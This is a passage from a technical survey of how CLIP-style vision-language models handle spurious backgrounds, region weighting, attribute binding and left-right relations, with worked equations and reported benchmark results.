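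Training has a larger effect. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, to stop inferring objects from their backgrounds. It reports fewer such errors with the vision encoder unchanged, which suggests that the rest of the model can learn to compensate for the encoder's bias. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated examples of some errors, which raised its accuracy on unfamiliar SpuriVerse errors from 35.2% to 78.4% but lowered its overall performance by 14%.

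## When regions are chosen or weighted wrongly

Encoding each region separately keeps much of the background out of the region's embedding, but it depends on finding the right regions and weighting them sensibly. Either step can fail even when the caption contains no difficult relation. Removing the background can also fail to help, because the background may have been useful or had little to do with the error.

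### When the detector misses an object

ComCLIP needs a sub-image for each object in the caption. When it can't find one, Jiang and colleagues use the whole image instead. If region $k$ is missing, the new image embedding becomes

$$v'=(1+w_k)\,v+\sum_{j\neq k}w_j\,e_j$$

The whole image, including its background, then counts for more, which is the opposite of what the method is meant to do.

The substitution also lowers the score, because a second copy of $v$ does not produce the rise that comes from adding vectors with different directions. Suppose that the whole image and every region have a similarity of 0.24 to the caption, any two image vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.7, and each sub-image has a weight of one third. The score then depends on how many sub-images ComCLIP found:

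| Sub-images found | Score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.268 |
| 2 | 0.260 |
| 1 | 0.251 |
| 0 | 0.240 |

Plain CLIP would give all four images the same score. The difference of up to 0.028 is more than twice the margin by which GCLIP chose the right picture of the man with the sign.

When a method chooses between two images for a caption, the wrong image often lacks an object that the caption names. ComCLIP then finds more sub-images in the right image, which raises that image's score. This improves accuracy, but the gain comes from the detector, not from better matching by CLIP. If the detector misses a small or half-hidden object in the right image, the same effect favours the wrong one.

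Vongala and colleagues acknowledge that missed or badly placed boxes can also harm GCLIP's scores. If a user leaves a missing region out of the sum, the sum has fewer vectors and the score usually falls. With a lower confidence threshold, the detector misses fewer regions but produces more false boxes, such as one around a pair of glasses for "sign".

To check for this problem, a user can record which objects the detector found in each image and report accuracy separately for pairs with and without missing regions. If accuracy improves over plain CLIP only when the wrong image is missing a region, picking the image in which the detector finds more of the named objects may be enough. A user can treat both images alike by leaving an object's region out of both if it is missing from either, but this discards the evidence that an object is absent.

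### When a misleading region gets a high weight

Region weights can be poor even when a region is found for every word. ComCLIP and GCLIP weight each region by its similarity to a word, and they compute that similarity with the same model they are trying to correct.

Suppose the caption is "a man throws a frisbee", and the wrong image shows a man and a dog but no frisbee. The detector returns the dog as its best match for "frisbee". CLIP associates dogs with frisbees, so the dog gets a similarity of 0.27. In both images, the man has a similarity of 0.23 to "man". The table leaves out the region for "throws" and uses invented numbers:

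| Region used for "frisbee" | Similarity to "frisbee" | Softmax weight, $\beta=100$ | GCLIP weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisbee in the right image | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Dog in the wrong image | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| The same dog, if CLIP had no such association | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

The dog gets a slightly higher weight than the real frisbee. A user cannot detect this mistake from the weights alone, because a correct region would also have a high weight. Comparing each of the highest-weighted regions with other likely words can help. If the region fits "dog" better than "frisbee", the detector has probably picked the wrong object. A user can also measure how strongly pictures of dogs without frisbees match "frisbee".

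A high similarity can have other causes too. *From What to How* (2025) looked for internal features that contribute more than expected to CLIP's confident predictions of ImageNet classes. It found over 220 failure cases, which involved words with several meanings, compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", text in the image, or spurious visual cues. Splitting a caption into single words could make ambiguity worse, because a word like "crane", which might mean a bird or a machine, loses the context that would settle its meaning. More detailed prompts made CLIP more robust in the study, although the benefit varied between types of failure. That improvement is a reason to prefer phrases such as "gray dog" to single words.

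### When rewarding confidence strengthens the wrong cue

Some test-time methods adjust the class descriptions to make the model more confident. *Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the standard procedure, called test-time prompt tuning. It makes many altered copies of the image, such as random crops, and keeps those for which CLIP is most confident. It then tunes the wording vectors $p$ to minimise the entropy $H$ of the average prediction $\bar P_p$:

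$$p^*=\arg\min_p H(\bar P_p),\qquad H(P)=-\sum_c P(c)\log P(c)$$

Entropy is high when the model is undecided and zero when it gives one class a probability of 1. With two classes, let $q$ be the probability of "waterbird". Then

$$\frac{dH}{dq}=\log\frac{1-q}{q}$$

This is negative when $q$ is above one half, so reducing the entropy raises the probability of the class that is already more likely. If a lake in a picture of a landbird has raised the probability of "waterbird" to 0.7, tuning moves it towards 1.

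*Fair Context Learning for Evidence-Balanced Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a green sleeping bag on a grassy field. Many crops show green texture, a long shape and an outdoor setting, which also fit the class "tank". If the model predicts "tank" for most crops, tuning makes it more confident in that answer. A majority vote over the crops doesn't help either, because they share the same misleading cues.

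Fair Context Learning first selects at most ten likely classes. It blacks out random parts of the image 400 times to estimate which regions support each class. It then tunes the descriptions so that regions shared by two classes favour neither. This resembles Ma and colleagues' Spurious Feature Eraser, which makes the model less certain about regions that may mislead it.

Yun and colleagues also estimated how much of the predicted class's lead came from regions that support rival classes. On ImageNet and its variants, this share was higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones. They measured CLIP before tuning, so the result links shared cues to errors but does not show that tuning strengthens those cues.

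Rewarding confidence helps on average. On four harder variants of ImageNet, test-time prompt tuning raised CLIP's average accuracy from 57.2% to 60.8%, and Fair Context Learning reached 62.9%. On ten specialised datasets, CLIP averaged 63.7%, prompt tuning 64.8% and Fair Context Learning 65.8%. But Fair Context Learning's lead over prompt tuning on these ten comes from one aircraft dataset, and both average 69.4% on the other nine. Fair Context Learning also lowered accuracy on two datasets where CLIP already did well, from 94.0% to 91.8% and from 88.3% to 86.5%. Regions shared by two classes may contain useful evidence as well as misleading cues.

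None of these tests reports accuracy by background, so a method could raise average accuracy while lowering it on unusual backgrounds. The masked-object test can check for this. If tuning increases the difference between the class scores for the background alone, it has strengthened the background cue.

### When merging objects loses information

Even correct regions with sensible weights can interfere with each other when a method adds them into one vector. In *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested this on CLEVR-HOPE, a set of generated scenes with simple shapes. They embedded each object's description, such as "large red rubber sphere", with CLIP's text encoder. Searching with a single object's vector worked almost perfectly.

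When the vectors were averaged for queries with several objects, the share of queries with the right image in the top ten of 1,000 images (Recall@10) fell from 0.230 for plain CLIP to 0.094. On photographs from Visual Genome, it fell from 0.259 to 0.208. Of 1,000 CLEVR-HOPE queries, 998 did worse on at least one attribute. When the match for colour improved, the match for shape got worse in 81% of cases.

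A simple model shows how averaging can lose information. Suppose that the vector of each phrase were the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. Then

$$(\text{red}+\text{sphere})+(\text{blue}+\text{cube})=(\text{blue}+\text{sphere})+(\text{red}+\text{cube})$$

The sum no longer shows which object is red. Real CLIP vectors do not add up this neatly, so some of that information may remain.

This result carries over only partly to ComCLIP and GCLIP. Prakash and colleagues merged text vectors made from scene annotations, while ComCLIP and GCLIP merge embeddings of image regions. Both also keep the whole-image embedding in the sum, which can preserve information that the separate regions lack, and compare the sum with the full caption. They are usually slightly more accurate than CLIP on two-image tests, so merging does not necessarily reduce accuracy. The risk from merging is probably greatest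 for GCLIP with long captions, because every extra phrase increases the regions' share of the sum. Prakash and colleagues also describe their experiment inconsistently. In the text, they attribute the 0.094 to averaging object vectors, but in the results table they call the method "steering", which elsewhere in the paper means shifting a query towards chosen attributes.

Prakash and colleagues also kept the objects separate and compared the set of objects in the query with the set in each image. An object in the query could match several objects in the image to different degrees, and the score also depended on how similar the objects within each set were to each other. This raised Recall@10 on CLEVR-HOPE to 0.682. But the objects in the images also came from annotations, so the method compared text with text and did not detect objects from pixels. The result shows what separate matching might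 achieve with a nearly perfect detector.

A user can test for interference by plotting accuracy against the number of objects in the caption. They can also compare each region with its own phrase, average these similarities and add the average to CLIP's ordinary score. If this method works better than adding the region embeddings, merging the embeddings is probably part of the problem.

### When the background did not cause the error

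All of these steps could work and still not help if the background was not at fault. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026), in *Concept Regions Matter*, separate background errors from other errors as follows:

1. They sort the patch features of an image into seven clusters.
2. They block attention to one cluster at a time and measure how much the score of the predicted class falls.
3. They turn these changes into a heatmap of the regions that support the prediction.
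4. A detector and a segmentation model separate the foreground from the background.
5. If the prediction is wrong, they compare the heatmap with both areas to decide whether the foreground or the background was responsible.
6. For foreground errors, GPT-4o judges whether the predicted and correct classes look alike, as a chimpanzee and a siamang do.

If $v^{(k)}$ is the image embedding with cluster $k$ blocked, the importance of the cluster for a class with text embedding $t$ is

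$$\Delta s_k=\cos(v,t)-\cos(v^{(k)},t)$$

On CounterAnimal, CLIP's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the images in the easy set and 46.6% in the hard set, where the backgrounds are less typical. Agarwal and colleagues attributed 6.23% of the errors in the easy set and 7.26% in the hard set to the background, which is about 2.0% of all easy images and 3.4% of all hard images. This 1.4-point difference explains only about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap in accuracy. Confusion between similar animals accounted for 60.4% of the errors on CounterAnimal.

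They then built COVAR, a dataset that changes one property of an image at a time. An image editor placed objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 different settings, which gave 33,000 images. Further edits changed the viewpoint, shrank the object or flipped the picture, among other things. The table shows results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives background errors as a share of all images:

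| Images | Accuracy | Errors due to background | Background errors among all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| Also upside down | 35.2% | 14.2% | 9.2% |
| Also a new viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% | 12.4% |
| Also a smaller object | 25.0% | 33.9% | 25.4% |

If this classification is right, the last column is roughly the most that removing the background could add to accuracy. Changing the viewpoint halves accuracy, but most of the additional errors are not caused by the background. Shrinking the object makes background errors much more common. In one example from the paper's supplement, CLIP recognises a large elephant on railway tracks but calls the picture a freight car when the elephant is small.

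However, the classification probably understates the influence of context. Placing the objects in new settings lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by 23.8 points on average, but errors attributed to the background make up only 7.5% of the edited images. The editing may have altered some objects, although people rated how well it preserved them at 4.86 out of 5. More likely, the usual setting had helped CLIP choose between similar animals. Without that setting, CLIP may still rely on the animal but confuse it with another species, which counts as a foreground error. Removing the new background would not restore the information that the usual setting provided.

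The foreground includes other prominent objects, such as a bucket next to an animal. If a dog causes CLIP to wrongly match a picture with "frisbee", the method would count this as a foreground error. A low share of background errors therefore does not rule out spurious relations between objects.

Tools can differ in how much importance they assign to the background. On misclassified Waterbirds images, the heatmaps gave it an average importance of 0.16, while TextSpan, an older method, gave it 0.04. Before removing backgrounds, a user should therefore inspect a sample of errors and test whether a neutral background corrects them. If it corrects few, another detector or weighting rule is unlikely to help much.

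### When the setting is useful evidence

A model can also answer correctly because of the background. Suppose the birds in a set of images are so blurred that their shapes favour neither class. If 95% of waterbirds but only 5% of landbirds are over water, and both are equally common, a model can classify 95% of the birds correctly from the background alone. Masking the background reduces its accuracy to 50%.

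Whether removing the background is worthwhile therefore depends on how often objects appear in their usual setting. Let $L$ be the accuracy that a method loses on usual backgrounds and $G$ the accuracy it gains on unusual ones. If a share $q$ of the images has the usual background, the method improves overall accuracy only when

$$(1-q)\,G>q\,L,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q<\frac{G}{G+L}$$

With ViT-B/32, the external variant of CounterfactualCLIP lost 14.0 points of accuracy for waterbirds on water and gained 20.9 points for waterbirds on land, so it would improve overall accuracy for waterbirds only if fewer than 60% of them were on water. For the virtual variant, which lost 14.5 points and gained 6.7, the limit is 32%. A user may accept lower average accuracy in exchange for better accuracy on rare cases, but higher worst-group accuracy does not show that the method will make fewer errors in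 everyday use. SegDebias also lowered average accuracy for the smaller CLIP models.

In image search, the setting is often part of the query. For the caption "A gray dog plays in the sand at the ocean", a method that suppresses everything but the dog would remove the sand and the ocean, which the user also asked for. Vongala and colleagues keep the whole-image embedding in GCLIP partly for this reason.

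Small objects are the hardest case because they provide the least evidence and the background influences the prediction most. Cropping is therefore worth trying before masking when the caption doesn't depend on position or size. On COVAR, cropping the edited images to 60–90% of their area raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 52.2% to 54.8%.

The model may also handle masked images poorly because few training images show an object surrounded by black. Agarwal and colleagues point out that when methods measure a region's importance by masking it, the results depend on whether the region is replaced with black, noise or blur. They avoid using a replacement by blocking attention to the masked patches. They describe doing this in every layer in the paper, but only in the last layer in the supplement. If they block attention only in the last layer, the remaining patches may already contain information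 from the blocked ones.

Users can run the same test with black and blurred masks to see how much the fill affects the result. If changing the fill alters more decisions than replacing plain CLIP with the region method, a small gain may depend on the choice of mask. Users can also mask images that CLIP already labels correctly and that have typical backgrounds, then count the new errors. These errors come from the lost context or the unfamiliar mask. If blurring the background causes far fewer of them than blacking it out, the black mask is probably part of the problem, although blurring also preserves some context.

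## Why weighted regions do not encode who does what, or where

Even if a detector finds every object and each region gets a sensible weight, ComCLIP and GCLIP do not represent who does what to whom. Both methods weight a region by how well it fits a word, and the words stay the same when two participants in a caption swap roles. Any difference between the scores of the original and swapped captions must therefore come from CLIP's caption embeddings. Whether another method can do better depends on whether CLIP's image embedding contains the relation.

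### Swapping the roles leaves the image vector unchanged

Take one photograph and the captions "a man bites a dog" and "a dog bites a man". The man is the subject of the first caption and the object of the second. In both cases, ComCLIP compares the man's region with "man", the dog's region with "dog" and the region that shows both with "bites". The three similarities are the same, so the softmax gives the same weights, and the new image vector is the same for both captions:

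$$v'=v+w_{\text{man}}\,e_{\text{man}}+w_{\text{dog}}\,e_{\text{dog}}+w_{\text{bites}}\,e_{\text{both}}$$

With $t_1$ and $t_2$ as the embeddings of the two captions, the final scores differ by

$$S_1-S_2=\frac{v'\cdot(t_1-t_2)}{\lVert v'\rVert}$$

Plain CLIP has the same formula with $v$ in place of $v'$. The weights add no information about who bites.

This result holds only if the method finds the same regions for both captions, the predicate word is the same, and the combined region does not depend on which participant the caption names first. GCLIP's smallest box around both objects also does not depend on that order. Rewording a caption can change the predicate word without changing the meaning. "A dog is bitten by a man" means the same as "a man bites a dog", but its predicate is "bitten", which may change the weights slightly.

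The misprint in Jiang and colleagues' equation makes no difference here, because it would mix up the words in the same way for both captions and the weights would still be the same. The weights can differ in the version of GCLIP that compares regions with the complete phrase, but they then depend on how CLIP matches the two phrases to a region, which is the kind of comparison the method is supposed to improve.

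The added regions can even cause an error. Suppose that the text encoder gives the first noun more influence, so a picture of the man alone fits "a man bites a dog" slightly better than the reverse. In this invented example, the photograph shows a dog biting a man:

| Image vector | Weight | Score for "a man bites a dog" minus score for "a dog bites a man" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 1.0 | −0.002 |
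| Man | 0.6 | +0.010 |
| Dog | 0.2 | −0.010 |
| Both | 0.2 | −0.002 |

Plain CLIP picks the right caption, but ComCLIP picks the wrong one because the weighted sum of the differences is +0.0016. The sum is positive only because the man's region fits "man" better than the dog's region fits "dog".

When two photographs compete for one caption, the regions do differ, and a participant's pose may reveal the right photograph. But on a test like Winoground, each photograph has the same vector for both captions. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two image vectors scaled to length one, a correct group score requires

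$$(t_1-t_2)\cdot(u_1-u_2)>0$$

The regions can change $u_1-u_2$, but this helps only if the caption embeddings differ in a matching direction.

The derivation also applies to "a cat left of a dog" and "a dog left of a cat". Masking keeps each object in its place, so the embedding of the cat's sub-image may encode that something is on the left. But adding the two embeddings can lose the connection between object and position, just as adding phrase vectors can lose the information about which object is red.

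Keeping the objects separate does not solve this by itself. Prakash and colleagues match the set of objects in a query with the set in an image. Their score compares the distances within each set, but these are distances between embeddings of descriptions such as "large red rubber sphere", none of which includes a position. A cat left of a dog and a dog left of a cat produce the same sets and distances, so they get the same score, although Prakash and colleagues describe it as sensitive to how the objects are arranged.

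### Whether the information is missing or unread

CLIP can fail to distinguish two arrangements because its embeddings lack the information or because the cosine score does not use it. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) examined which cause applies to *attribute binding*, the connection between an attribute and its object, in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*. They used scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. For each kind of object, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the object's colour from CLIP's unchanged embedding. The test scenes contained only colour-object combinations absent from the probe's training data.

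On CLEVR, a set of generated scenes with simple shapes, the probes were 96% accurate with image embeddings and 100% accurate with text embeddings, where chance is 12.5%. On generated pictures of animals, they reached 95% and 100%. But CLIP chose the right caption over one with the attributes swapped only 50% to 58% of the time, where chance is 50%. Each encoder records which object is red, but the comparison between the image and text embeddings does not use that information.

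A probe can also do well on an encoder that was not trained to bind attributes. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders only to recognise which attributes were present, and probes on these encoders still scored 66% for images and 85% for text. These scores are a better baseline than 12.5%, and the text score leaves a gap of only 15 points.

Stronger evidence comes from repairing the comparison. The researchers trained a matrix $A$ that changes only the text embeddings, using captions with swapped attributes as negative examples:

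$$s=v\cdot A\,t$$

This method, LABCLIP, raised accuracy on unfamiliar combinations from 58% to 95% on CLEVR and from 50% to 94% on the animal pictures. Both colour arrangements sound equally natural, so a preference for plausible captions cannot explain the gain. The image embeddings must have contained the information already.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, examined how it is stored. They averaged the embeddings of all scenes containing a given object, then tried to rebuild each scene's embedding as the sum of two such averages. For the animal pictures, the sums explained 75% to 84% of the variation, depending on how they computed the averages. Subtracting one object's vector and adding another's also worked. On CLEVR, the edited embedding was almost always closest to the embedding of the scene with the same object swapped.

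A sum of object vectors can preserve colours, because the "red" in "red cube" describes one object and can be part of that object's vector. "Bites" and "left of", however, are relations between two objects. A sum of a man vector and a dog vector can represent these relations only if each vector depends on the object's role, so that a man who bites has a different vector from a man who is bitten. ComCLIP adds more object vectors to an embedding that, at least in such simple scenes, already consists mostly of object vectors.

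Uselis and colleagues also suggest why the two encoders disagree. They trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's scene embeddings from lists of colours and shapes. For unfamiliar combinations, the predicted embeddings usually showed which colours and shapes were present, but for CLIP's image encoder they identified the right objects less than 20% of the time. CLIP does not seem to follow a simple rule for turning "red" and "cube" into a vector for a red cube. Without a shared rule, there is little to make its image and text encoders agree on new combinations.

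### An argument that one vector cannot represent everything

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, they argue that no training could fix the problem, because the cause is CLIP's geometry. They consider any model that turns images and texts into vectors of length one and compares them by cosine similarity. They say such a model cannot represent any two of the following at the same time: basic content, attribute binding, spatial relations and negation. In their proofs, however, they only try to show that representing basic content rules out each of the other three.

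The argument assumes a simplified world with clearly distinct objects, one representative image and text for each, no more objects than the embedding has dimensions, and encoders that place every vector in its ideal position. The vector for an image of two objects, $x$ and $y$, should be similar to the vectors of $x$ and $y$ and dissimilar to those of all other objects. Kang and colleagues add the wanted similarities, subtract the unwanted ones and look for the vector with the highest total. If the vectors of all objects sum to about zero, that vector is the sum of the vectors of $x$ and $y$, scaled to length one.

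Next, they treat an attribute as a small addition to an object's vector. Let $i$ be an image vector and $t$ a text vector, with $\delta$ a small number and $p$ and $q$ the strengths of the two colours. For a red car and a black ball, the sum is proportional to

$$(1-\delta)\big(i(\text{car})+i(\text{ball})\big)+p\,t(\text{red})+q\,t(\text{black})$$

A black car and a red ball give the same sum, so the model cannot tell the two images apart.

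The proof's weak point is its choice of the vector with the highest total. The content requirement is only that the right objects score higher than the wrong ones, and many vectors meet it. For example, let $u$ be a direction perpendicular to the shared vector $m$ and to all the object vectors. Images and captions of the red car with the black ball can use $\sqrt{0.99}\,m+0.1\,u$, and those with the colours swapped can use $\sqrt{0.99}\,m-0.1\,u$. A matching image and caption then score 1 and a mismatched pair scores 0.98, while the ranking of the objects does not change. A real model would have to fit a huge number of such distinctions into a few hundred dimensions, which may be difficult, but the proof does not show that it is impossible.

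The proof for spatial relations has the same gap. It compares three images. The first shares the objects' locations with the second and their relation with the third. The parts of the vectors that represent the arrangement, $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, should therefore satisfy

$$e_1\cdot e_2>0\quad\text{and}\quad e_1\cdot e_3>0$$

Kang and colleagues again pick the vectors that maximise a total of wanted minus unwanted similarities. This makes $e_3$ the opposite of $e_2$, so $e_1 \cdot e_2$ and $e_1 \cdot e_3$ cannot both be positive. But the conditions are easy to meet with other vectors. If $e_2=(1,0)$, $e_3=(0,1)$ and $e_1=(0.71,0.71)$, both products are 0.71.

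Experiments also contradict the strongest reading of the result. Uselis and colleagues trained two-encoder models from scratch on synthetic scenes, using cosine similarity in a single 512-dimensional space. The models recognised both individual attributes and unfamiliar combinations almost perfectly once training covered enough of the possible objects, which was about half when there were 400 and about 30% to 40% when there were 2,500 or more. In the main experiments, the encoders received symbolic descriptions instead of pictures, so this shows that the geometry allows such performance, but not that training on web images would achieve it. LABCLIP also recovers the colours in two-object scenes simply by reprojecting CLIP's embeddings, although Kang and colleagues write that this cannot provide the missing properties.

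Their proposed remedy is useful whether or not the proof holds. It keeps CLIP unchanged and computes the cosine similarity between every word piece of the caption and every patch of the image, producing a grid called a *dense cosine similarity map*. Words such as "above" match no particular patch, so the method replaces their rows with fixed random numbers that serve as labels. A small neural network then turns the grid into a score. It is trained on about 20,000 examples, including swapped attributes and reversed positions.

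Kang and colleagues compared it with other ways of using the same synthetic training data. What's Up, which comes from earlier work by Kamath and colleagues, consists of photographs of objects in different positions. All rows use CLIP's ViT-B/16:

| Method | What's Up (chance 25%) | COCO object pairs (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 30.5% | 45.9% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 25.5% | 49.1% |
| Small network on the two final embeddings | 25.4% | 53.6% |
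| Similarity map without fixed rows | 48.6% | 55.5% |
| Full similarity map | 62.6% | 70.9% |

Only the versions that keep the separate patches and words improve clearly. They require a user to store almost 200 vectors per image and run the network for every image and caption. Ordinary classification can also get worse. On a test with 102 kinds of flower, accuracy fell from 67.7% to 52.9%, and to 43.7% for a version trained on COCO photographs.

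### A mirror test for left and right

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested ten image encoders to find out whether pooling discards information about left and right, or whether the information survives but matching images with captions fails to use it. The encoders were five versions of CLIP's ViT-B/16 trained on different data, three SigLIP 2 models and two convolutional networks.

Mirroring a photograph exchanges left and right but changes little else. If $z(I)$ is the embedding of a photograph and $z(FI)$ that of its mirror image, the part that changes sign is

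$$z^-=\tfrac12\big(z(I)-z(FI)\big)$$

The photograph scores higher than its mirror image for a caption with embedding $t$ exactly when $z^-\cdot t>0$. This test requires only embeddings, so it works even with an online service that returns nothing else.

Comparing a photograph with its mirror image requires a control because a model may score unmirrored photographs higher regardless of the caption. One encoder scored the original higher than its mirror image in 63.1% of cases with the correct caption, but also in 62.1% of cases with "left" and "right" swapped in the caption. Only the difference between these two rates is evidence about the relation. After this correction, all ten encoders scored between 47% and 51% on the left-right photographs from What's Up, so none did measurably better than chance.

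But a linear probe on $z^-$ identified left and right with an accuracy of 77% to 99%, so the embeddings contained information that caption matching did not use. To rule out bad wording as the cause, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tried 22 ordinary phrasings of the relation, which scored between 48% and 56%. They then searched a million generated captions for each encoder. Nine encoders stayed near chance on photographs not used in the search. For the tenth, a convolutional network, the search found captions with a median accuracy of 68%, but no user would type the winning one, which begins "somewhat a picture of the the blanket".

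The embeddings contain less than a full relation. In these photographs, a chair or table stays in the middle and a smaller object appears on one side of it. Knowing which side of the frame the small object is on gives the right answer for 101 of 102 pairs. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou point out that an embedding therefore needs to record only where one object is, without linking each of two objects to its place. On VSR, a test with ordinary and often cluttered COCO photographs, probes on the image embedding did no better than chance.

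### When pooling loses the arrangement

A stricter test has to move both objects. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou pasted two cut-out objects onto a plain background and rotated their arrangement in steps of 90 degrees, keeping each object upright. This produced four images, with object A to the right of, below, to the left of and above object B. The left and right images differ only in that the two objects have swapped positions. The test has 300 such sets of four.

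Probes on the image embedding identified whether the objects were side by side or one above the other in 99.8% to 100% of cases. But they identified which object was on which side in only 46% to 59% of cases, where chance is 50%. More flexible classifiers did no better, apart from one result of 61%. They did detect an artificial signal of the same size that the researchers had planted in the embeddings, so a lack of training data is unlikely to explain the poor results.

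The patch features still contained the arrangement. A fixed rule applied to them chose the right one of the four relations in 81% to 99% of cases, where chance is 25%. In these images, the information is lost when the encoder combines the patches into one vector, so neither a caption nor a correction to the text embeddings can recover it.

### Weighting patches by position

The rule that recovers the arrangement is also a way of weighting image regions, but it uses position instead of similarity to a word. Each patch $j$ has a horizontal coordinate $x_j$, which runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right edge. With $p_j$ as the patch feature and $N$ as the number of patches, the *spatial moment* of the image is

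$$X=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}x_j\,p_j$$

For "A left of B", the method adds a spatial term to the ordinary score:

$$S=v\cdot t+\kappa\,\frac{X}{\lVert X\rVert}\cdot(t_B-t_A)$$

Here $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the embeddings of "a photo of a A" and "a photo of a B", and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the spatial term. The method uses vertical coordinates in the same way for "above" and "below".

Suppose an image has only four patches. A cat is at the bottom left and a dog at the bottom right, with a wall above them. The similarities are invented:

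| Patch | $x_j$ | Similarity to "cat" | Similarity to "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | −1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Top right | +1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bottom left | −1 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Bottom right | +1 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

The average similarity is 0.16 for both words, and it would still be 0.16 if the animals changed places. Weighting by position gives

$$\text{cat: }\frac{-0.10+0.10-0.30+0.14}{4}=-0.04,\qquad \text{dog: }\frac{-0.10+0.10-0.14+0.30}{4}=+0.04$$

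The cat is therefore on the left and the dog on the right. Before scaling, the spatial term is $0.04-(-0.04)=+0.08$ for "cat left of dog" and −0.08 for "dog left of cat". Scaling $X$ to length one changes the size of these numbers but not their sign. The wall has no effect because its left and right patches cancel out.

ComCLIP's weights stay the same when the two objects change places in the caption, whereas $t_B-t_A$ changes sign. The method that uses this difference also leaves the word "left" out of the spatial term, so it does not matter that CLIP embeds "left" and "right" almost identically. The relation word only determines which name to subtract.

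The patch features need some care. They have to be comparable with text embeddings, and applying CLIP's final layers to each patch separately does not achieve this. With features made that way, the rule was right in only 13% of the left-right cases on What's Up, so it usually had the direction reversed. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou instead divide the pooled embedding into contributions from the patches. If $h_j$ is a patch feature before pooling, $\mu$ the pooled average and $g$ the layers after pooling, then

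$$p_j=g(\mu)+J_g(\mu)\,(h_j-\mu)$$

$J_g(\mu)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$ at $\mu$. Averaging these $p_j$ with the encoder's own pooling weights gives the ordinary image embedding. The same encoder had an accuracy of 77% with them.

### Results on 118,287 images

The method stores the two moments next to each image embedding, so a search still needs only inner products. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested it on 118,287 COCO photographs with queries such as "a dog to the left of a sofa". The competing images contained the same two kinds of object in the opposite arrangement. The ranges cover all ten encoders:

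| Test | Ordinary score | With spatial moment | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right, right image beats a reversed one | 51–53% | 81–96% | 50% |
| Left/right, right image first among 21 | 5–6% | 37–75% | 4.8% |
| Above/below, right image beats a reversed one | 50–53% | 78–93% | 50% |
| Above/below, right image first among 21 | 4–7% | 29–61% | 4.8% |

These gains are large for a method without any training, and they were measured on real photographs. But the test suits the method, because its labels are based on the centres of the objects' bounding boxes, and a spatial moment estimates something close to those centres. On VSR, the rule scored about 74% on average.

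The results on What's Up also need a caveat, because the best encoder scored 99.0% with the right object names and still scored 87.5% with names taken from another photograph. Those names probably still helped to locate the furniture and the smaller object, since the reference object is always a piece of furniture. All ten encoders did better with the right names, by 11 to 23 points.

Searching the whole collection remains difficult. The intended image came first for 0.3% to 1.4% of left-right queries with the ordinary score and for 1.3% to 3.7% with the spatial moment. These percentages understate the results' usefulness, because many other photographs may fit such a short query equally well. They also show that the method works best for choosing among images that already contain both objects.

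### Where the spatial moment fails

The method needs to be given the two objects in the query and the relation between them. The results above use queries that state all three explicitly. When a language model rephrased the queries and a simple parser had to recover the three parts, the parser succeeded for only 37% of left-right queries. The rest received the ordinary score, and average accuracy on the left-right pairs fell from 87% to 63%. The rephrasing alone had almost no effect, so a better parser could recover much of the loss.

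The objects must also be unambiguous. A moment gives each name one average location, which is of little use for "the chair" in a room with six chairs. Accuracy was three to four points lower on queries that failed the researchers' checks for clear objects. The method covers only left, right, above and below from the viewer's position. It does not apply to "in front of", to the chair's own left side, or to a verb like "bites", which has no coordinate.

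The spatial term makes ordinary caption retrieval worse. The parser found a relation in 4.4% of Flickr30k captions and 6.5% of COCO captions, and nearly all of these relations were vertical. For the COCO captions with a relation, the share with the right image ranked first fell from 29–53% to 19–30%. Over all captions in the two collections, the loss was 0.5 to 1.5 points. Correctly parsed captions lost even more, so parsing errors were not the main cause.

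This probably happens because the spatial term varies between images about as much as the ordinary scores of the best candidates do. An image with the wrong objects can therefore move ahead of the right one. A user could avoid much of this by first selecting images that contain both objects, then applying the spatial term only to those. Captions without a spatial relation keep their ordinary scores.

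### Comparing the centres of detected boxes

A more direct method is to locate both objects with a detector. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou gave the two names to OWLv2, a detector that accepts any object name, and compared the horizontal centres of the best boxes. On What's Up, this method was 99.0% accurate, the same as the spatial moment with the best encoder. On VSR, it was 77.5% accurate on the 99% of cases where OWLv2 found both objects, compared with 76.3% for the moment on all cases, a difference within the margin of error.

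The advantage of the moment is speed. OWLv2 took 0.16 to 0.27 seconds per image on a graphics processor, and it has to run again when the object names change. Using stored moments to score all 118,287 images took less than a millisecond per query when the researchers processed many queries together.

This advantage disappears for a short list of candidates. GCLIP already runs a detector on each of its ten candidates and has a box for each noun. Comparing the centres of these boxes, as ReCLIP does, would require almost no extra computation and provide the left-right information that adding the region embeddings cannot. The comparison would not help with a role swap, because either participant can be on the left.

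### Whether training can add relations

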